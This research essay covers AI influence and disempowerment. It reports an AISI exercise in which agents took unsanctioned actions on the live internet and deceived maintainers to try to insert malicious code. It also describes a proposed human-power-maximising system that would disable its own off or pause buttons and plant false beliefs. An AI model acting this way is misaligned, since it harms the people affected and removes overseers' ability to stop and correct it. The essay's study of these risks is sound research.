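Experiments can test whether actual AI systems overstep their instructions, and why. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues) measured unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models across 11 test environments, varying six strategic and six non-strategic features of the environments. If the models overstepped mainly because it served some goal, the strategic features should have explained most of the behaviour. Instead, the two groups explained about equal amounts, and the strategic share did not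 change in more capable models. The paper did find some evidence that sensitivity to conflicts between goals is increasing.

A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber-security exercise that staff stopped on 28 July 2026, within an hour of noticing unusual traffic. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

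In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived people to win approval for it. A maintainer caught the code and refused it. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI attributes the actions to persistence at a difficult task, which is how trouble begins according to power-seeking arguments. But the conditions were unusual. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even with the right instructions. AISI isn't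 yet certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

This case shows a weakness of measuring only exercised influence. The maintainer kept the malicious code out of the project, so by that measure the agent changed nothing there. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

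### Changes that others accept

Influence is often welcome, and an AI system with none would be useless as well as harmless. The tenant who prefers 22 gains from A's heating, and would gain from a stronger heater if the old one couldn't reach 22. In Harris's simulations, when the two agents always had the same goal, their POWER rose and fell together, so neither had a reason to limit the other.

People can also agree to changes that they would otherwise reject. Suppose U offers B a rent reduction that B values more than the comfort of a room at 18. If u_B covers the whole arrangement, B is better off than in the baseline, and heating the room to 22 is no longer a rejected change. A utility function that covers only temperature would still show a loss and give A a reason to block a deal that both tenants want.

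Bargaining sometimes needs no payment. If U is home only in the evening and B only during the day, A can heat the room to 22 for the evening and let it cool to 18 by morning. Each tenant gets their favourite temperature, and a more capable A can carry out this agreement better than a person with a valve could.

These agreements depend on what each side can do without an agreement. With a working window, B can cool the room from 22 to 20 and cut U's utility from 1 to 0.5, so U has a reason to negotiate. When the controller holds the room at 22, B has nothing to offer or withhold, and any concession depends on U's goodwill.

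The baseline also matters for consent. Suppose A first installs the controller and then offers B a room at 20 degrees. B gains 0.5 compared with the controller, so it would be sensible to accept, but B is still 0.5 worse off than in the original room at 18 degrees. An agent that can worsen the alternative can get consent to almost anything. If the agent created the baseline in order to get consent, that consent doesn't show that the change is acceptable.

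### When everyone has an agent

If more people let AI systems act for them, B may have one too. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study this situation in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Each person, or principal, hands every decision to one agent, and the agents then play a game with each other. Welfare is the average of the principals' utilities.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a coast road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces the road's value to each car by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the coast road.

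| First car | Second car | Utility of first car | Utility of second car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Motorway | Coast | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Coast | Motorway | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Coast | Coast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. They could average 4 if one took the coast road. That car would lose 1 and the other would gain 3, so a payment of 2 from the second car to the first would leave both better off. Both taking the motorway is a failure of cooperation, and it occurs even if each car's preferences exactly match its passenger's. If a passenger would rather take the coast road to see the sea, there is also a failure of control.

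Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, after putting both utility functions on a common scale. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- Individual capability is the share of the available utility that an agent secures, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other.
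- Collective capability is how much of the welfare lost to selfish play the agents manage to recover by working together.

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare can fall below the best possible:

shortfall ≤ (4K/n) Σ_i m_i(1 − IA_i) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from agents wanting the wrong things. IA_i is individual alignment, m_i is the strength of principal i's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between utility functions. The second term is the loss from agents playing badly. w* is the best welfare the agents could reach, w₀ is the worst they would reach if each responded perfectly to the others, w_ε is the worst they would reach given their actual mistakes, and CC is collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' utilities into the principals' units.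 R is a remainder that is zero if the conversion is the same for everyone or if all the agents have the same preferences.

A separate result is that the less similar the preferences are, the further the best possible welfare may fall below the ideal in which everybody gets their favourite outcome. Suppose U likes 22 and has A set the valve, while B has an agent for the window. If B also likes 22, the tenants' average welfare can reach 1. If B likes 18, no temperature gives an average above 0.5, however capable the agents are. The preferences determine the highest possible average, and the agents' capability affects how close they come to it. For example, if both tenants like 22 but A mistakenly sets the valve to 16, the average is 0.

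No single measure is enough to guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues construct games where every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable on its own, but the only equilibrium loses nearly all the possible welfare. The same can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical. Even perfect alignment combined with perfect individual and collective capability guarantees only that no principal could do better without another doing worse, so the agents may still give one principal's wishes more weight than a fair average would.

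The researchers randomly generated games with about ten outcomes and varied one of the four measures at a time, holding the others at 0.9. Average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment affected average welfare more than capability did, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed play, because estimating capability requires knowing which better outcomes the agents missed, and an observer may never see those.

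In a delegation game, only principals count towards welfare, so people without an agent are left out. A family living beside the motorway, for example, isn't included in the average, no matter how much traffic passes their home. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by contrast, treats combining the preferences of everyone an AI system affects as an alignment problem in its own right.

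## How serving one person can cost others their influence

An AI system can take away a bystander's influence without making any change the bystander rejects, as A's controller does to the tenant who likes 22 degrees best. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study such losses in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best rooms and times for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. Nobody has to intend this, and the assistant may have no information about what the others want.

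### Measuring a bystander's loss

Their model has a user, a bystander and an assistant, and only the assistant learns. Its training rewards it for raising the user's effective empowerment, the information that the user's actions carry about later states under the policies everyone actually follows. The bystander's empowerment plays no part in the training. Yang and colleagues measure it afterwards, as a side effect, by adding it up over time:

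J_B(π_A) = E[Σ_t γ^t E_B(S_t; π_A)]

Here E_B(S_t; π_A) is the bystander's effective empowerment in the state at time t when the assistant follows the policy π_A. The disempowerment that a trained assistant causes is then

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

If D_B is positive, the bystander's actions matter less with the trained assistant than with the reference one. Relative reachability can miss this loss, because a state may still count as reachable when only someone other than the bystander can bring it about.

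B's measured loss of influence depends heavily on which reference version of A is used for comparison. Suppose B tosses a coin each day to decide whether to open the window, without seeing the valve. If the reference A picks a valve setting at random each day, B has 0.16 bits of influence per day. If it leaves the valve at 18, B has 1 bit. The table gives B's loss in bits per day for three trained versions of A, compared with each reference.

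| What the trained A does | B's empowerment | Loss, if the reference A acts at random | Loss, if the reference A leaves the valve at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sets the valve to 22 | 1 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Always sets the valve to 16 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Cancels the effect of the window | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |

An A that always heats the room to 22 takes away all of B's influence. But compared with a random A, it appears to take away very little, and it seems to help B simply because it is predictable.

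### When trade-offs add up

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when an assistant disempowers a bystander. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do in the same state, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, with later steps discounted. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

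η × δ_B > ε

For example, if the trained assistant makes four extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's influence by half a bit, and the bystander gains at most 1 bit elsewhere, the bystander's losses are at least twice the gains.

When an assistant helps its user in a way that reduces a bystander's influence, it typically does so by closing a bottleneck. For example, if it puts a box in the only doorway between two halves of a grid, the user may have more room to move, but the bystander can no longer get through.

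The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption about gains elsewhere, since a bystander who loses more than they gain has lost overall. Finding ε in a real case would require knowing every way the assistant happens to help the bystander, which is about as hard as measuring the disempowerment directly.

The proof also counts some losses more than once. Suppose A's controller takes 1 bit a day from B forever, compared with a valve left at 18, and γ = 0.9. B's total discounted loss is 10 bits. But the theorem's loss for a single day's action already includes all later days, so it is 10 bits every day, and the discounted sum over all days is 100. The inequality holds only if ε is large enough to cover the other 90. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how disempowerment happens than for calculating how much will occur.

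### Four hundred small grids

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to see how often this happens. It is a set of simulated 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each follow a standard path-planning program to a goal square, where they earn a reward and get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error over episodes of 50 steps.

The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and another to help the user reach its current goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although according to an appendix this assistant observes the user's goal and so has little to infer. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of at most 5 percentage points.

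| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The bystanders lost influence in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it. In a layout where a box trapped the bystander in a corner, an assistant that could move any box left that one in place because the user never had a goal there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

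Adding the power to freeze raised the rate from 58% to 96% under goal inference, but not under empowerment maximisation, where it went from 31% to 27%, a drop within the range of chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as disruptive noise, which freezing removes. The empowerment-maximising assistant's training score is already calculated as if the bystander moves at random, so that assistant has less reason to freeze it.

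This explanation is incomplete, because random behaviour by others can be a reason to interfere. In the room, A could increase its own capacity by bolting a window that B opens at random. In the grids, however, the score is calculated over futures in which the bystander keeps moving at random, whatever the assistant has learned to do, so planning to freeze the bystander earns the assistant little credit. A more realistic score might restore the incentive to interfere. The low figure of 27% may therefore be due to a simplification in the calculation, and designers shouldn't rely on empowerment maximisation to keep bystanders safe.

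### What the percentages measure

Yang and colleagues use an assistant that acts at random as their "no assistance" reference. In the layout with the trapped bystander, a random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free the bystander by accident. The trained assistant doesn't, so it counts as disempowering the bystander, although it would have taken nothing away compared with an assistant that does nothing. The random reference has the opposite effect when the assistant can freeze the bystander. A random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander too, so the bystander starts with less to lose, which makes the 96% more striking.

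The definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. If the experiments used that rule, an assistant with no systematic effect would leave the bystander with less empowerment than a random assistant would in about half of the layouts. Only the 96% rate is far above that. Rates between 43% and 61% would be weak evidence of harm, and a rate of 27% would mean that the assistant usually left the bystander with more empowerment than a random one did.

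The definition also doesn't match the estimation procedure in the appendix. The definition measures the bystander's influence while the trained assistant is acting. The procedure starts from a state and tries each of the bystander's possible first actions. Everyone, including the assistant, then acts at random, and the procedure records only where the bystander ends up three steps later.

The trained policy therefore affects the estimate only through the states it leads to. The same procedure, applied to the room with the temperature in place of the bystander's position, would replace A's controller with a random valve. B would get 0.16 bits, the same as under the random reference, so the measured disempowerment would be zero. If the experiments followed the printed procedure, they show that trained assistants arrange the boxes in ways that leave bystanders fewer options, but they don't directly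 measure how much an assistant cancels the effects of a bystander's actions.

The definition would have been hard to apply as written because the bystanders follow a path planner. In a given state they nearly always make the same move, so their effective empowerment would be close to zero. The procedure has them act at random instead, which gives a measure closer to their capacity for influence.

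The layouts are not a neutral sample either. The printed method for generating them boxes the user in at the start and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's path. This gives the assistant plenty to do for the user and gives the bystander a good position to lose. (It should also have ruled out the layout with the trapped bystander, so the experiments may have departed from it.)

Finally, the bystanders never adapt. A person who kept finding a box in the doorway might take another route, complain, or move the box back. Such responses could reduce the loss, or give the assistant a reason to do more to prevent them. Yang and colleagues say they held the bystanders' behaviour fixed to keep the first test simple.

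Most of these problems don't affect the comparison between the two objectives, because both assistants faced the same layouts and the same reference. Changing the objective raised the rate from 31% to 58% when the assistant could move any box, and from 27% to 96% when it had the power to freeze. Even on a generous reading of the other figures, what designers train someone else's assistant to do matters a great deal to a bystander.

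### Adding up both people's empowerment

One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version, which adds the two with equal weight, in 110 new layouts where each agent had to pick up a key before it could enter its goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. Training on the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the other 48%.

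The bystanders also earned more reward, but the users earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues don't claim to know which weights would be right. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take, which may be unrealistic.

The user inevitably loses some influence when a route or resource can serve only one person at a time. But adding up everyone's influence in bits is a poor way to decide who should lose it. The total is the same whether U has 2 bits and B has none, or each has 1. A could even increase the total by taking away B's last choice, if U gained slightly more influence than B lost.

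### Considerate agents

An assistant can also take account of how well others will do, instead of how much they can influence. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent a reward that includes other agents' expected future returns. In the version where everyone acts at once, the reward at each step is

α₁r₁ + Σ_i α_i Σ_j P(r_ij) r_ij

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, r_ij is a reward function that agent i might have, and P(r_ij) is its probability. Each α is called a caring coefficient. If every coefficient except α₁ is zero, the agent is selfish, and if α₁ is zero, it ignores its own reward. In another version, the others act only after the agent has finished, and the agent receives a single bonus at the end for the value of the situation it leaves them.

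In one test, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that needed a key, and there was only one key. The researchers set one agent's coefficient, α₁, to 1 and varied the other's.

| Coefficient for the other agent | What the considerate agent does | Its reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
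| Above 1 | Lets the other go first and waits | −33 | −25 |

The considerate agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the other a loss of 90, so it returns the key for any coefficient above 1/90. It loses 8 by letting the other go first and spares the other a loss of 8, so it does this only if it cares more about the other than about itself. As with the key, an agent can avoid a great deal of harm to others with little loss to itself, and it will do so even if it gives them only a very small weight.

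In harder conflicts, the agent's behavior depends on the exact coefficient. In another example, walking through someone's garden upsets its owner. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent takes a longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence at a cost of 50, and the fence forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

The room example is also sensitive to the coefficient. Suppose the window is shut, U likes 22 and B likes 18, and A's own reward is U's comfort. If the coefficient for B is below 1, A sets the valve to 22, and if it is above 1, A sets it to 18. Both tenants get 0.5 at 20 degrees, but no coefficient makes A prefer that compromise. A would choose it under a rule that gave priority to whoever was worse off, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose a similar variant.

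They acknowledge several problems. People's rewards may be on very different scales, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Someone has to supply the probabilities for what others want. An agent that expects a penalty at the end for the state it leaves behind may have a reason never to finish. Designers could also set the coefficients so that the agent harms people.

Whether such an agent protects a bystander's influence depends on which preferences it thinks the bystander might have. If it is certain that B likes 22 degrees, it will accept a controller that holds the room at 22. If it considers a wide enough range of preferences, the bystander's expected return becomes much like POWER, calculated for the bystander instead of the agent.

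### An aggregate of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should have no task of its own and aim only to increase people's power and distribute it fairly among them. The system needs a model of what people would do if they had various goals, and of what would result, but it doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revise the proposal and derive most of it from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet.

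They begin with a person's capability to attain a single goal. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The capability of person h in state s is

C_h^g(s) = 1 if s is in g
C_h^g(s) = γ_h × E[C_h^g(s′)] if s is not in g and events can still continue

It is 0 if everything has ended outside g. Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. The expectation uses the person's likely behaviour, including mistakes, and averages over the goals other people might have.

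A person's power combines these capabilities over all the goals they might have:

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_h^g(s)^ζ

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂k bits. One of the axioms requires a preference for reliability, which makes ζ greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. At that value, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂2 = 1 bit, while a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

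The last formula combines the power of everyone the system affects:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξI_h(s))

People with little power dominate this sum. One axiom requires that someone with practically unlimited power add nothing to it. Another requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raise the total, provided the weaker person doesn't end up with more. The axioms allow any ξ above zero, and the 2025 paper sets it to 1.

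In the room example, each tenant's possible goals are the four temperatures during the hours when that tenant is at home. The example uses ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 and ignores the discount for delay. In the first two rows of the table, U is home only in the evening and B only during the day.

| Arrangement | U's power | B's power | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U can choose any of the four temperatures for the evening, and the room is always at 22 during the day | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.32 |
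| Each tenant can choose between two temperatures for their own hours | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both are home together, and U alone chooses among the four temperatures | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2.09 |
| Both are home together, U chooses the warmer or the cooler pair of temperatures, and B chooses within the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

For the first row, P is −log₂(2⁻² + 2⁰) = −log₂1.25 = −0.32. For the second, it is −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. P is higher for the equal arrangement, although both rows have the same sum.

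B has no choice in either the first or the third row, but scores −2 bits in the third. The temperature in the third row depends on U's wishes, which the system treats as unknown, so B has only a one in four chance of getting any particular temperature. In the first row, B is certain to get 22 degrees, which counts as one goal attained. The measure therefore gives B a lower score for depending on an unpredictable person than for living with a fixed result. An information-theoretic measure gives B zero in both rows.

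### How much protection it gives

With ξ = 1, the aggregate falls when a person loses their last choice, however much one other person gains. If U and B have 1 bit each, P is 0. If A takes away B's bit, P stays below 0 no matter how much power U receives.

The protection is weaker against a group. If three tenants have 1 bit each, P is −log₂1.5, or about −0.58. Taking away one tenant's bit raises P if the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others, who also start with 1 bit each, cannot outweigh the loss of a person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one tenant against a thousand others, ξ would have to be about 10. P would then depend almost entirely on the person with the fewest bits. Heitzig and Potham accept that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and defend them as a version of minimal individual rights.

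The number of people also affects the score. Three tenants with 1 bit each score lower than two tenants with 1 bit each, although nobody has less power. This isn't a problem when comparing arrangements for the same tenants, but it would be for a system that influenced who moved in. Heitzig and Potham expect very large settings to raise questions about population ethics and about who counts as human.

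The list of possible goals is another weak point, as it is with POWER, because extra colours for B's lamp could make up for the loss of the window. An appendix to the 2026 paper acknowledges that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that people could manipulate the list. It suggests treating every possible state as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

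### What such a system would do

The system looks beyond the present moment. Its long-term objective is

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ]

where the sum runs over present and future times u, γ_r discounts later ones, η penalises unequal power over time and ρ penalises uncertainty. The system is more likely to choose actions with a higher L but doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham add this randomness because their measure almost certainly leaves out something important about power, which full maximisation might drive to a very bad level, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

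In several simple cases, the objective leads to sensible behaviour. A system that maximised channel capacity would give a person as many options as possible, but people choose badly from long lists. Heitzig and Potham model this with a rationality parameter β_h and find that the best number of options is about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 6 when β_h = 2 and ζ = 2.

The system would also check instructions. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99. If the system acts immediately, the person's capability for each goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation first, capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the delay.

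The experimental evidence is limited. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one person, who stood behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without any information about the person's goal. But with only one person, the experiment couldn't test whether the formula shares power fairly, the question that matters most to bystanders.

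Heitzig and Potham also describe incentives that many people would not want an AI system to have:

- It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, since people would lose its help for good. It would normally leave a pause button working, but not always. In one calculation, where people had 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, it disabled the pause button too unless the chance of someone pressing it at each step was below about 1 in 11.
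- It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if this helped them coordinate.
- It might gain more power than the people it was helping, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it could use.
- It might withhold things that people could use to harm themselves or others.
- It might concentrate resources in one person's hands if power grew steeply enough with resources.

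Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, because the system would produce them only when they increased people's power as measured by the formula. But if the formula leaves out something people value, such as not being deceived, they could lose it even as their measured power increased. The pause button is a particular concern, because people would most want to use it when the system's model of them was wrong, and the system would use that same model to decide whether to disable it. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

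### Losing influence gradually

A person can be one assistant's user and a bystander to many others. Suppose ten managers each have a scheduling assistant, and each assistant gives its own manager half a bit more influence over the calendar but reduces every other manager's influence by a tenth of a bit. Each manager gains 0.5 bits from their own assistant and loses 0.9 bits to the other nine, so all ten end up with less influence, even though each is right that their own assistant helps.

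Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. In their account, as AI systems replace human labour and thinking, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, rather than through the sudden takeover that discussions of AI risk often imagine. *Position*, the version published at a machine-learning conference, distinguishes two ways in which people keep these social systems in line. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems need human participation to function, which tends to keep them aligned with what people want.

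People have bargaining power when others need their participation, as B does when the window works. A company that needs workers has a reason to offer conditions they will accept, even if no law requires it. If AI systems could do all the work, that reason would disappear even if no one took away anyone's rights.

The argument doesn't require AI systems to seek power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says people could lose control even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) had already argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that doing what people intend isn't enough for safety. They want AI systems to treat preserving human agency as a separate objective, which is broadly what Heitzig and Potham try to provide.

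Small losses are easy to miss if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose B's capacity falls by 0.1 bits each year, from 1 bit to zero in ten years. Comparing each year with the one before shows a loss of only 0.1 bits, so the full loss of 1 bit appears only in a comparison with the original room.

Whether B could regain that influence is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic means of restoring it. Having little influence at one moment isn't enough to meet this definition. People could meet it while being numerous and prosperous, and even while holding formal authority. For example, they might keep the legal right to overrule automated systems after the institutions they needed to exercise it had decayed.

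Several papers try to explain how a gradual loss of influence might become permanent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a sequence that begins when AI systems allocate resources to whatever attracts the most attention. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more decisions. People lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, then the ability to challenge them, and the arrangement becomes irreversible. The paper calls this the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment. That is a strong claim, because the sequence has many steps and the outcome depends on all of them. For example, an institution could have people keep making some decisions to preserve the skill, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

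*Who's in Charge?* suggests that people's loss of influence could start with individual users. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, but produce work that doesn't reflect human values, more and more important work will fail to reflect those values. Competition would spread the problem even if nobody preferred the result. This depends on the teams' values being distorted in a consistent direction, and on buyers and voters being unable to tell the difference or unwilling to give anything up for it.

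*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the main reply, examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues along with a similar one. It credits gradual scenarios with considering society as well as technology, but objects that they don't describe the social side in enough detail to make clear how the loss would happen. It also points out that these accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

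The objection identifies a gap in the argument. People who lose influence gradually keep some of it for much of the process, and they could use their votes, money and work to stop the loss. A convincing scenario has to explain why they wouldn't. They might not notice the loss, they might think each step is worth the influence they give up, or they might be unable to act together, like the ten managers, none of whom would gain by giving up an assistant alone. These explanations call for different remedies. Better measurement would help people who hadn't noticed, but the ten managers would need an agreement that bound all of them, even if they knew exactly what they were losing.

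## Influence that works through other people's choices and preferences

People can make every decision themselves and still lose influence if someone else shapes how they decide. Suppose A can't touch the valve but persuades B to keep the window shut by warning that winter air is dangerous. A has then changed the temperature through B's choice. This roughly fits Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, which Oberman cites. For Dahl, one person's power over another is measured by how far the first can bring about actions that the second would not have taken anyway.

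### Changes in what others do

An early measure of this kind began as a training signal. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted artificial agents to cooperate in games where each one does better in the short run by being selfish. They gave agents extra reward for affecting what other agents did. After agent k acts, the method works out how another agent j would have behaved if k had acted differently. The reward for k is

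c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) · p(ã | s_j) ]

The first distribution describes j's next action given what k actually did. The second is j's average behaviour over all the actions k might have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the first distribution differs from the second and is zero when they are the same.

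Suppose A controls the valve again and sets it to 18 or 22 equally often. B opens the window on 90% of the days when the valve is at 22 and on 10% of the days when it is at 18. B therefore opens the window on 50% of days overall, and either setting earns A 0.53 bits. Now suppose A chooses 22 on nine days out of ten and B responds as before. B's average rises to 82%, so 22 earns only 0.04 bits and 18 earns 1.79. Averaged over A's choices, the reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. If A always chose 22, it would earn nothing even though it would cause B to open the window on most days, and effective empowerment has the same limitation.

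Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two apple-gathering games. In both, groups that included agents trained with the reward collected more apples in total than groups without such agents. One of these agents learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside their field of view.

That influence was helpful, but the formula rewards influence whether or not it helps. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find non-cooperative ways to affect others, as A does in the room when it earns its reward by making B uncomfortable enough to get up. The researchers thought messages avoided this problem. In a second experiment, agents could send symbols to each other and earned the influence reward for any effect the symbols had. Listeners could ignore the symbols, and their actions were trained only on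 their own rewards. The researchers argued that a message would therefore change a listener's behaviour only if it contained something useful. This is reasonable when listeners get prompt and accurate feedback over a very long training run, but a person with a bad adviser may take years to find out, or never find out.

A change in behaviour is also a poor guide to how much is at stake for the person affected. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure agent i's impact on agent j by j's expected returns:

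U_{i→j}(s, a) = max_{a_i} Q_j(s, a_{−i}, a_i) − min_{a_i} Q_j(s, a_{−i}, a_i)

Q_j is how well j can expect to do, relative to its long-run average, after the agents take the listed actions in state s. The formula holds everyone else's action fixed and compares the best that i could do for j with the worst. If each day in the room is independent of the others and B likes 18 degrees best, A's impact on B is 1 when the window is shut and 0.5 when it is open. If B had no window, B could not respond to A, so the influence reward would be zero, but the impact would still be 1 because A would decide whether B was comfortable.

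### Steering a crowd

A platform may affect each of its users only slightly and still have a great deal of influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for such cases:

P = sup_f (1/|𝒰|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here 𝒰 is the set of participants, z(u) is the data on participant u under the platform's present conduct, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the platform took action f. For each available action, the formula averages the size of the change over participants, and then it takes the largest of these averages. It therefore measures how much the platform could change the data, compared with its present conduct. Suppose a change in recommendations leads one viewer to watch two more hours of some genre each week and another to watch two fewer. Total viewing of the genre stays the same, but the platform's power over these two viewers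 is at least 2 hours.

The name comes from research on predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of that research, gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can change the traffic when drivers see them.

A platform that wants accurate predictions can learn how its participants behave or steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video platform could reward creators for being consistent, which would also make their audiences more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform's performative power limits how much better steering can do than learning. If that power is low, the platform can do little better than learn from existing data. In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each individual, because people will put up with any change that harms them less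 than the service benefits them. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have no power.

Performative power is a maximum, so the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used this bound to study online search in *An engine not a camera*. In 2017 the European Commission fined Alphabet €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own shopping-comparison service in its search results, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how far a search engine can redirect traffic by rearranging a page.

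The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results before the user saw them. It picked an arrangement at random for every search. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people.

| Change to the page on Google | Fall in clicks on the original first result |
|---|---|
| Move it down one position | 42% |
| Move it down two positions | More than 50% |
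| Move it down and add advertisements or shopping boxes | 66% |

The last figure covers only searches where Google itself shows such boxes. The effect of ranking looked even larger on Bing, but the participants made few Bing searches, so that estimate is less precise.

These are relative changes, while performative power as defined here measures absolute change. If people originally clicked the first result in 40% of searches, a 42% fall would mean about 17 fewer of these clicks per hundred searches, so performative power would be at least 0.17.

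Random assignment rules out the possibility that people click the first result only because it is the best, so this is strong evidence about a single search. It is weaker evidence about what a search engine could do over several years, because the sample was only eighty people and the arrangement changed from one search to the next, giving them little chance to notice a lasting decline and change their habits. A search engine that permanently buried useful results might drive people to a competitor.

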